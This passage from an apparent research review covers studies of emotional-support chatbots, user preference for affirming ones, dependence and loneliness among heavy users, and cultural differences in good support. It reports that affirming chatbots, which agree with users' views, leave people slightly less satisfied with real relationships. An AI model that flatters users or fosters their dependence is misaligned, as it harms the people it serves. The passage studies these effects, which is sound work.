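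Over that time, people felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. But this didn't make them feel better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-life interactions than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot led participants to expect that it would take a friend, relative or partner more effort to understand them. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations). This somewhat supports the worry about friends, but the experiment tested agreement with people's views rather than the template.

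People may choose a narrow repertoire anyway. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots, 54.6% said they most wanted to keep using the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

Using AI for support can also change where people seek support next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes of conversation, only those who had wanted the AI rated it above a human listener. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whatever they had first wanted.

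Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to an AI every day. Participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. The data appear to come from the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). In that trial, heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, according to a summary in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025). Participants chose how much extra to use the chatbot, so loneliness could have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

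These trials compare types of chatbot, topics or sources of support. Ibrahim and colleagues checked how often their chatbots affirmed users, and Shi and colleagues examined how behaviour in the conversations related to later preferences, but neither compared a wide repertoire with a narrow one. A direct test would give people the same model for several weeks, with instructions that produced either a wide or a narrow mix of strategies, and ask how they felt after each conversation and a month later.

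### Good support in other cultures

The right repertoire may also depend on culture, and the main datasets can't show how. ESConv is in English, and the HEART paper warns that its benchmark reflects Western norms of emotional expression.

The ten tactics in the Reddit studies come largely from North American and European writers, and such lists may leave out forms of support that matter elsewhere. The researchers removed expressions of gratitude, terms of endearment and religious phrases such as "Praying for you" because they were rare in the sample, so a supporter who often used them would not be counted as using a wider range of tactics.

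Asking more questions may not be an improvement everywhere either. Based on earlier research, *Social Support in Two Cultures* predicts that European Americans will find support more effective when they have asked for it, while Japanese people will find it less effective. It also predicts that Japanese people will value emotional support more than help with the problem itself. If so, a chatbot that asked "What kind of help would you like?" might suit an American user, but its support might seem less sincere to a Japanese user.

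Therapists already adapt treatment to culture. *A new therapy for each patient* (2018) lists culture, reactance and patient preferences among the characteristics for which researchers have combined studies of tailored treatment. Some complaints about chatbots recur across countries, however. The counsellors who tested Chinese support systems for Yang and colleagues also criticised repetitive validation and premature advice.
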